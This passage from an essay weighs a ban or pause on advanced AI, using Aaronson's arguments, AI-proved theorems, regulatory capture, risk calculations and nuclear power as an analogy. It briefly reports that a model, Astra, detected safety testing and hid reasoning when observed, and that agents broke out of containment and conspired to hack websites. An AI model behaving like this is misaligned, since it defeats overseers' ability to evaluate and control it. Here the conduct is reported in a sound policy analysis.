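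A freeze would still forgo whatever the next models would have added, and nobody can list that in advance. If governments had imposed the limit that campaigners wanted in March 2023 and kept it, GPT-4 would still be the most advanced model available. In September 2025, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), Aaronson wrote that GPT-5 could help him when he got stuck on a proof but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper. Fourteen months later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model, 6.2 Astra.

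Yudkowsky and Soares accept this drawback but think society is "mostly not clamoring" for such developments. That is hard to reconcile with the market 80,000 Hours describes, in which a company that holds back loses customers to rivals that release something better.

### The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

Aaronson wrote in 2023 that a language model smart enough to be "genuinely terrifying" must surely also be smart enough to prove deep theorems that people can't, perhaps including the Riemann hypothesis and P≠NP. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. P≠NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Aaronson admitted that he might accept a small chance of catastrophe to get answers to questions like these.

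On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. P≠NP is still open, but on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP≠VNP, which researchers had seen as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. Aaronson then raised his confidence that P≠NP is true from 95% to 96%, and wouldn't guess whether a proof would come the next day or in a year.

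Opponents of a ban can say that Aaronson's hopes were justified, because he wanted answers to great questions and AI answered one of the greatest with a proof that hurt nobody. Without AI, the wait might have been long, though perhaps not very long. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted, without AI, a 900-page proof that mathematicians are still working through.

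Supporters of a ban can point to the other half of Aaronson's sentence. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The speed of the advance also weakens the claim that superintelligence is safely distant. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

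Aaronson claims that a terrifying model could prove deep theorems, but it doesn't follow that a model that can prove deep theorems is terrifying. Its talent may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that some knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties, and that a later model will at some point exceed people. Physics gives Pinker some support for now. Aaronson's 2023 list of things a model might explain also included quantum gravity, but Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens on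 a realistic theory of it and failed.

It is also unclear whether people are learning anything. OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October, and the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs was yet understood by any human. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems and could not read the paper without an AI's help. Since then, others have cut the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines, and leading mathematicians are starting to follow it, according to Defector. If the goal is understanding, a slower supply of theorems might be better.

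### How much harm is too much?

Aaronson's second argument was that language models had done almost no damage. The worst he could find was cheating on term papers, emotional distress and future shock. He asked why curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until the harm reached 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters.

That threshold is much lower than it sounds. Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and 0.001% of that is less than half a death. If an American court finds that a chatbot caused even one of the deaths in the lawsuits against OpenAI and Google, the technology will have crossed Aaronson's threshold in the United States. This would not justify a ban, since cars exceed the threshold a hundred thousand times over and remain legal. But opponents of a ban could no longer say there is nothing to compare, and would have to weigh harms against benefits, as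 people do with cars.

A month after that essay, Aaronson wrote that one major human tragedy caused by generative AI might make him support a pause. Waiting for a tragedy is reasonable if the first one is small and people notice it, but neither is certain. 80,000 Hours describes safety tests in which Astra detected the testing about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model after the testers told the company that they couldn't establish whether it was safe.

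### Crying wolf

Aaronson also worried that if critics called every rude or confidently wrong chatbot a "dangerous alignment failure", the public would soon dismiss "AI safety" as code for elitist scolding. He wanted to reserve that label for cases where AI had harmed someone or helped with something like fraud.

GPT-2 is the standard example of a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish it in full for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a small version first, then larger ones. By August two young computer scientists from Brown University had trained and published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Llama 3.1, a later model whose weights are also public, has 270 times as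 many parameters.

OpenAI was wrong about the danger of GPT-2, whose prose tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, but it was less wrong about what such models would eventually do. The phishing emails that fooled people in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues resemble the impersonation and spam that OpenAI had feared. A false alarm can make people doubt later warnings, but those warnings may still be true. Sceptics have a poor record too. Alexander accuses Pinker of having believed at every stage since GPT-2 that AI was unlikely to get much more intelligent.

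The public hasn't reacted as Aaronson feared, either. About two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the incidents of 2026 involved real break-ins rather than rudeness. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) recalls that sceptics twenty years earlier said they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium problems. Aaronson wrote that all of this had now happened, and that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation. Someone can agree with that and still doubt that a ban is the answer, but it makes the complaint about crying wolf much weaker.

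### Useless and terrifying

In 2023 some critics called GPT a glorified autocomplete and also wanted it shut down at once. Aaronson could follow the argument that GPT should not exist because it worked too well, but he had more trouble with this one. He thought it showed contempt for ordinary users, as if experts could see through the machine and everybody else would be fooled.

Aaronson asked the signatories of the pause letter for a coherent reason to stop. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he wrote, then GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, and companies should hurry to build it. A few days later, in *Quips are what I've got*, he added that if the models were only "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues, they could hardly plan to take over the world. Customers would find them useless and drop them, and a pause would only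 delay that.

Several of Aaronson's readers answered that a bad product can be dangerous because it is bad. People have spent money and effort on rain dances and Ponzi schemes, so they might well act on the advice of a machine that merely sounds intelligent. He said this argument also had to assume that most people are fools. It doesn't really need that assumption, because a sensible person can believe a wrong answer about a medicine, and the lawsuits over chatbots mostly concern people who were young or unwell. His charge of incoherence applies only to the few people who expect a useless machine to seize power.

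Another commenter turned the charge on Aaronson, asking how he could think the models were both a "galactic leap" and benign. He replied that he thought they were one or the other. By September 2026 he was writing that the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, had already started. By his reasoning from 2023, he could no longer count on the models being benign.

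### Force, and who has the right to use it

Restricting something people want takes force. Aaronson's example was the War on Drugs, with its surveillance and prisons. The alternative he saw was a lasting regime of firings, boycotts and public shame. He also mentioned human genetic enhancement and prediction markets as peaceful technologies that governments restrict on arguable grounds.

The comparison with drugs fits a ban on using language models much better than a ban on training them, which would bind only a few companies. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that hardly anyone keeps dozens of top-end AI chips at home. They are not keen on regulation in general, and they believe that the US Food and Drug Administration kills more people by delaying medicines than it saves. But American states require a licence to cut hair, and they argue that it would be odd if governments could not restrict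 the one technology that, in their view, would kill everybody.

But a narrow ban might not stay narrow. As algorithms improve, the police would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually university departments and start-ups. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that which AI services could continue would depend on how well inspectors could check that nobody was using the chips to develop stronger models. If inspection is poor, the ban has to be broader. They also suggest building kill switches into AI chips, which would give governments a new kind of control over computers. All this coercion would achieve less if rivals abroad did not stop.

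Aaronson also raised the question of legitimacy. When critics asked who gave OpenAI the right to release its models on an unsuspecting world, he asked who had given anyone the right to release the printing press, electric power or the internet, and by what right anybody could take language models away now that people had tried them. He later asked the signatories of the pause letter whether their reasoning would have stopped those earlier inventions too, and whether governments should have paused the printing press to prevent Europe's wars of religion.

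This is a strong objection to a ban that rests only on not knowing what a technology will do. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky's side can easily answer that AI, unlike the printing press, could become to humans what humans are to orangutans. As for who has the right to decide, elected legislatures prohibit things all the time, and they have a better claim than a company or a list of signatories. A ban on future models also takes away nothing that people already have, although some would lose a treatment or a tool that they never knew they could have had.

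### Rules that suit the market leaders

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began asking for restraint, which made some people suspicious. David Sacks told them to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI companies were playing up security dangers because they planned to sell security products. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley accepted that there might be regulation but said the companies "can't write the rules", according to the reporters Huang and Isaac in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*.

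Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses the rules to keep competitors out. A large company can afford the lawyers, auditors and test facilities that a licence requires, and a new one often can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Dario Amodei means what he says, but argues that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf is especially doubtful about placing outside evaluators inside the companies. If they earn as much as AI engineers, he argues, people invested in Anthropic will be paying them, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will soon apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company's fraud came out.

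Karpf wants stronger government enforcement, so he objects to the companies' plan rather than to regulation. A ban is less open to this objection than Amodei's plan, because it would forbid the leading companies' own next products. Some of the leading companies' employees support a ban anyway. The Los Angeles Times quotes two who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, and neither has an obvious commercial reason to do so. The critics have their own interests. Jensen Huang sells chips to companies that want to train large models, and Aidan Gomez, who called Amodei's plan a cartel, runs a competitor.

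A temporary pause is more vulnerable to the objection that it protects incumbents. During the pause, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could presumably keep selling the strong models they already had, while no newcomer could lawfully train one to compete. If the pause lasted long enough, it would protect them whether or not they had lobbied for it.

### Power in the hands of officials

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new American department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. It would also decide which advanced models companies could release. A government with those powers could favour its friends or keep the best models for itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also object on safety grounds. They argue that restricting AI to a few approved organisations creates single points of failure and weakens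 society's ability to cope when something goes wrong. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

This worry arose in practice in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to block Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed the precedent but thought the government had acted from bad motives and "like a clown show". One of his hosts said that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful.

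But the government did this without any licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not prevent officials from intervening. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would probably restrain them more than the powers they used in June. A flat prohibition would leave them even less discretion, because they could not approve superintelligence for anyone, including companies they favor. MeriTalk reported Sanders's argument that the present arrangement also concentrates power in "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". He is right, but companies lack the government's power to imprison people.

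### Is superintelligence too vague for criminal law?

A criminal law should let people know in advance what it forbids, and American courts can strike down one that does not. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the wording of the Sanders–Casar bill fails this test. The bill covers superintelligence and any "precursor" characteristic that "could lead to" it. It lists six of these, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, but the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The penalties also apply to people who break the rules recklessly, without intending to.

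If Schlangen has read the bill correctly, neither Casar's assurance that no one is coming for ChatGPT nor the reply that a ban would leave current chatbots in use is reliable. Supporters could answer that they fear AI-driven research most, and that a law should cover it even if it has already begun. They would then have to exempt existing products or stop promising that the ban won't affect them. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Reason notes that the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

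Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* raises a simpler objection, that you can't ban something that doesn't exist. But legislatures can, and Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, when nobody was known to have cloned a human being. The law defined the offence as a physical act, placing in a woman an embryo created by means other than fertilisation. The nearest equivalent for AI is a training run above a stated number of operations, though any such limit becomes less effective as better algorithms achieve the same results with fewer operations. A test of what the model can do stays relevant for longer, but makes it much harder for developers to know in advance what is illegal. Legislators could reserve prison for breaches of the compute limit and let a regulator enforce the capability tests, with a warning first, but that would give officials more discretion.

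## How large must the danger be to justify giving up the benefits?

Most people who want a ban accept that it would mean losing some benefits, and most of their opponents accept that advanced AI carries some risk. They disagree about how large the benefits and the risk are. Nobody knows, but a short calculation shows which quantities matter most.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a government can either let developers build advanced AI now or ban it for T years first. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if they build it now, and q the chance if they build it after the delay. Let N be the number of people alive, b the number of lives AI would save each year, and c the probability that the ban holds.

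If the ban holds, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by p − q, which saves (p − q)N lives on average. Since it holds only with probability c, the expected saving is c(p − q)N. The cost is T years without the benefits, or Tb lives. Assuming that people lose the benefits even if the ban leaks, delay pays when

c(p − q)N > Tb

Dividing both sides by cN gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the delay, Tb/(cN).

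These inputs are illustrations, not estimates. Let N be 8 billion, b 10 million and T ten years. The delay results in 100 million deaths, or 1.25% of everyone alive. A ban that is certain to hold (c = 1) saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than 1.25 percentage points. If the ban has only a one in four chance of holding (c = 0.25), that threshold rises to 5 points.

The reduction can't be larger than the risk itself. Someone who accepts the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers would need the delay to remove a quarter of the danger if the ban were certain to hold, and all of it if c were 0.25. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% should reject this ban even if safety researchers could use the delay to remove all of the danger.

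The number of lives AI would save is as uncertain as the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI prevented every one of those deaths from its first year, the break-even at c = 1 would rise to 7.75 points. That assumption is very generous to AI, since no medicine reaches everybody in a year. Counting life-years instead of lives can lower the break-even. If the average patient saved gains 10 years and the average victim of a catastrophe loses 40, the original break-even of 1.25 points falls to about 0.3.

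The break-even also depends on what happens when a ban leaks. If a failed ban leaves everyone with the medicines anyway, c cancels out of both sides and the break-even returns to 1.25 points. But a leak might shift the work to less careful developers. If c is 0.5 and each failure adds one percentage point of risk, the break-even rises from 2.5 points to 3.5.

### What if the delay teaches nobody anything?

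If p = q, the left side of the inequality is zero, and the ban sacrifices Tb lives without reducing the danger. It could even increase the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Slower progress spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds to the first danger without reducing the second. Unless researchers learn something in the meantime, q will be higher than p.

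Gan considers a regulator that promises to limit monthly risk and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety researchers must halve the danger almost six times. A laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would need about 17 months to do this. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with the delay it may take at most 30. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

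Under one policy in the paper, the laboratory does safety research before developing stronger models. Even if that research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. These figures depend on forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Surveys about extinction don't help much, because they estimate p, and the case for delay depends on p − q.

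### Counting people who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. If the calculation includes 80 billion future people as well as the 8 billion alive now, the break-even falls from 1.25 points to about 0.11 points. With trillions of future people, almost any reduction in risk would justify a very long delay. Bostrom himself made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

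Some people reject the idea that the interests of hypothetical future generations should decide the question. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to giving AI a special moral framework that people do not use for housing, medicine or even war. Counting future generations also makes no difference if we learn nothing from the delay, since a benefit of zero is still zero when multiplied by a trillion people.

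### The Faust parameter

The benefits include knowledge as well as lives saved. In his essay defending GPT's existence, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. The name refers to the legendary scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own parameter might be as high as 0.02. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, more than the ten-year delay would cause in the example above.

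One of Aaronson's readers replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below about 30%, so Aaronson should oppose AI by his own standard. Even the survey's median of 5% is above his 2% limit. But that limit is the risk he would accept for knowledge alone, and someone who also expects cures for diseases could consistently accept more.

The bargain also offers only two options, accepting the risk or never learning the answers. A person who would accept a 2% risk on those terms might not accept it to learn the answers ten years sooner. The Faust parameter is therefore better suited to judging a permanent ban than a pause.

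### Never bet everything

Scott Alexander answered Aaronson with the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. It gives the fraction of their money that gamblers should stake if they want it to grow as fast as possible over many bets:

f = w − (1 − w)/o

Here w is the chance of winning and o is the profit on each dollar bet. Alexander imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet on coin flips at even odds and guesses right 75% of the time. The formula gives 0.75 − 0.25/1 = 0.5, so the gambler should bet half the money, or $500.

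Betting all of it looks better on average, because each flip increases the expected sum by 50%. After five flips the average is about $7,600. But the gambler has a 76% chance of being broke by then, and after 50 flips the chance of having anything left is less than one in a million. A gambler who bets half each time can expect the money to grow by about 14% per flip in the long run.

Whenever w is below 1, f is too. Even with a 99% chance of winning 100 times the stake, the gambler should keep about 1% back, because someone who has lost everything can't bet again. Alexander thinks that science and technology are excellent bets, and that society should take them whenever it can survive losing. If society developed ten technologies, each with a 50% chance of going well, it would probably suffer some disasters but end up much richer. If each failure meant extinction, humanity would have a 1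 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten.

The Kelly criterion can't determine how much risk of extinction is acceptable. It is meant for gamblers who can divide their stake, and nobody can expose only half of civilisation to a superintelligence. Taken literally, it would also forbid anything with any chance of causing extinction, however small. Alexander doesn't go that far. He grants that the first vaccination carried a minuscule risk of killing everyone, and he finds the idea of a world that never tries to build AI depressing.

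A small risk becomes a large one if it is taken many times. If each new generation of models carried a 1% risk of extinction, fifty generations would carry a risk of about 40%. A gambler can limit the danger of repeated bets by staking less on each one. The closest equivalent for AI is to advance slowly enough that people can stop after a small failure, which supports pacing or a pause better than it supports a permanent ban.

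### How much is more wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, but when γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a limit no matter how high income rises.

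Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. In his example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society should keep the AI running until the ratio reaches growth divided by risk, which is 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold, having taken a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is only 5. The ratio already exceeds that, so society should never switch the AI on.

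In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10% a year, or if it makes everyone infinitely rich immediately. He repeats both calculations assuming that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
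|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones prefers the lower rows because when γ is 1 or below, a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income. In the lower rows, extra wealth justifies very little danger, but longer lives justify a great deal, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra dollars. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends far more on medicine than on economic growth.

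In this model, with infinite income and γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does, because all later generations would live longer too. This result holds only if the choice is now or never. If society could wait and adopt a safer AI later, nearly all those generations would get their longer lives anyway.

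Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research, and that it may be best to wait while such research lowers the risk. He also describes his annual risks of 1% and 2% as made up. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended Jones's model to include the option of pausing. A correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases the original code had got wrong.

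Jones (2025) took up safety spending in a later chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* An American whose life is worth $10 million by the usual official measures should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

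Growiec and Prettner (2025) are more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that if nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, a planner acting for humanity might do best to forgo AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. As in Jones's model, this conclusion may not hold if well-being can rise without limit.

### When is the best time to launch?

Bostrom did as much as anyone to make philosophers take extinction seriously, so his 2026 paper surprised many of his readers. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, rather than never, then increases life expectancy if

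(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any p below 97%. The result relies heavily on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Since few people want to choose between now and never, Bostrom also works out the best length of delay. Safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r, while people die at a yearly rate m₀ before launch and m₁ afterwards. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

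T = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, the best delay is about eight months. At an initial risk of 50%, it is a little over nine years. With no safety progress at all, people should launch at once unless the risk is close to certain death, in which case they should never launch.

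The delays are short partly because Bostrom simplifies an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate would mean 200 million deaths next year, over three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people alive are young enough to wait a decade with little danger of dying. Using the actual death rate of about 0.8% in the same formula lengthens the eight-month delay to roughly ten years.

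Bostrom argues that people should generally wait longer if they value distant years less than near ones. They should launch sooner if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. A society that gives priority to the old, sick and poor should also launch sooner, because they have the least time to wait. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely. An earlier pause might use up the public's patience, or end in a sudden jump in AI capability if chips and algorithms had kept improving.

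The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now and ignores most of what they want. Haggstrom thinks the average person would refuse the chance to live to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom never mentions.

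In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that many people also have parents who would benefit from an early launch. He added that concern for existing people was one part of a sensible moral view, not the position he would take all things considered. Another critic wrote that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality.

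It is less clear how much people care about the distant future. A participant in the same discussion cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not treat extinction as uniquely bad when asked a plain question. More did when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but only the second guarantees that someone is left to rebuild. People who think this matters should accept less risk than either model allows. The developers may accept more. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

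### Can caution decide the matter?

All these calculations need probabilities that nobody can measure, so some people would rely on the precautionary principle instead. In the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Governments can act before they have proof, but they still have to consider the cost. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe, much as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would.

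The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action. A regulator who keeps a medicine off the market until it is proven safe leaves patients exposed to the disease. Similarly, the principle forbids building a superintelligence, because it might kill everyone, but also forbids banning one, because people might die of a pandemic that it could have stopped. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people pay attention to some dangers and overlook others.

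He still supported a narrower form of precaution. When nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe, he proposed that regulators may guard against the worst outcome as long as they consider the costs and dangers of doing so. Even if AI would have prevented every death, a ten-year delay would result in about 620 million deaths. That would be appalling, but humanity would survive it, so the rule supports delay if the time would make AI safer. It gives much less support to a permanent ban, because people would then face every other threat to their survival without any help advanced AI could have given.

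## Did opposition to nuclear power do more harm than good?

When Scott Aaronson defended the existence of GPT in 2023, he said he constantly thought about the example of nuclear power. In his account, the activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world from nuclear weapons, meltdowns and radioactive waste. They burdened the industry with bureaucracy and raised its costs, on the principle that a reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough. Aaronson says power companies burned more fossil fuels instead, so the activists helped create today's climate crisis. He adds that this judgment could itself be reversed if global warming turned out to be the only thing preventing another ice age.

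There is strong evidence that nuclear power is safer than the fuels Aaronson has in mind, and fairly good evidence that countries burned more of those fuels when they closed reactors. It is much harder to show that activists were the reason so few reactors were built.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) gives the deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity produced. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Comparing total deaths would be unfair because coal supplies far more of the world's electricity than nuclear power does.

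| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure is based on 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and 2,314 from the Fukushima accident of 2011. Chernobyl's toll is disputed. In 2005 the World Health Organization suggested 4,000, and other reports from those years ranged from 16,000 to 60,000. The high estimates are based on the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation cause some cancers. Even if Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, the nuclear rate would rise only to about 0.7, less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

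The figure for coal is probably too low. It comes from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have better pollution controls than most. Our World in Data calculates that, if recent research on air pollution is right, coal's worldwide rate could be between 93 and 224. None of these figures includes deaths from climate change.

But an average can hide the risk of a rare disaster. Nearly all the deaths from hydropower happened in 1975, when the Banqiao dam in China failed and killed about 171,000 people. Without that event, hydropower's rate would be 0.04. An accident far worse than Chernobyl could raise the nuclear average just as much.

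### Closing reactors that already worked

Germany had 17 reactors in early 2011, and they produced about a quarter of its electricity. Angela Merkel's government had recently extended their working lives. Then an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March, and three reactors at Fukushima melted down. About 250,000 Germans protested over the following weeks. The government permanently closed eight older reactors and ordered the rest to close by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

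*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. The researchers trained an algorithm on hourly data from German power plants to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and other factors, then compared its predictions with and without the closures. In this comparison, coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The estimated cost was about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, the researchers found that local air pollution rose by around 12%.

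Jarvis and colleagues (2020) show in a later draft that German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while the country's renewable capacity more than doubled. The new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal, but much of their output replaced nuclear power instead. A faster decline in coal would therefore have prevented most of the 1,100 deaths.

The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The original $12 billion was about €10.6 billion at 2017 exchange rates, so the new range is between a quarter and nearly three quarters lower. According to Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, the published version uses data up to 2019 and allows for the possibility that closing reactors made Germany build renewables faster.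 The second change would lower the cost, since any extra wind power replaces some coal, but Deschenes doesn't explain how much of the reduction came from either change. The figure of 1,100 deaths a year, which some people still quote, comes from the working paper.

Even the lower figure is large compared with the benefits. Closing reactors reduces the risk of an accident and the cost of storing waste, but the economists concluded that a government would have to overestimate those dangers significantly to think the closures worthwhile. Most Germans either disagreed or had not seen the estimates, and 81% supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey.

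This is the best evidence for Aaronson's claim, because working reactors were closed for political reasons. Protests had begun in the 1970s, and opposition to nuclear power was one of the Green Party's founding causes. When the Greens entered government in 1998, they helped negotiate the first plan to close every reactor. Merkel's reversal also required the accident in Japan, but that accident would hardly have led Germany to close its reactors without forty years of campaigning against them.

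Japan went further and suspended all 54 of its reactors, which had supplied around 30% of its electricity, within about a year. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) collects the main estimates of the consequences. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that about 4,500 people died from cold between 2011 and 2014 because electricity became more expensive and people heated their homes less. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated that Japan could have avoided around 23,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017.

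The accident itself killed far fewer people, most of them through causes other than radiation. The Japanese authorities counted 2,313 deaths among evacuees from causes such as stress and disrupted care, and nine in ten of the dead were over 66. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation found no harm to residents' health that it could directly attribute to radiation from the plant.

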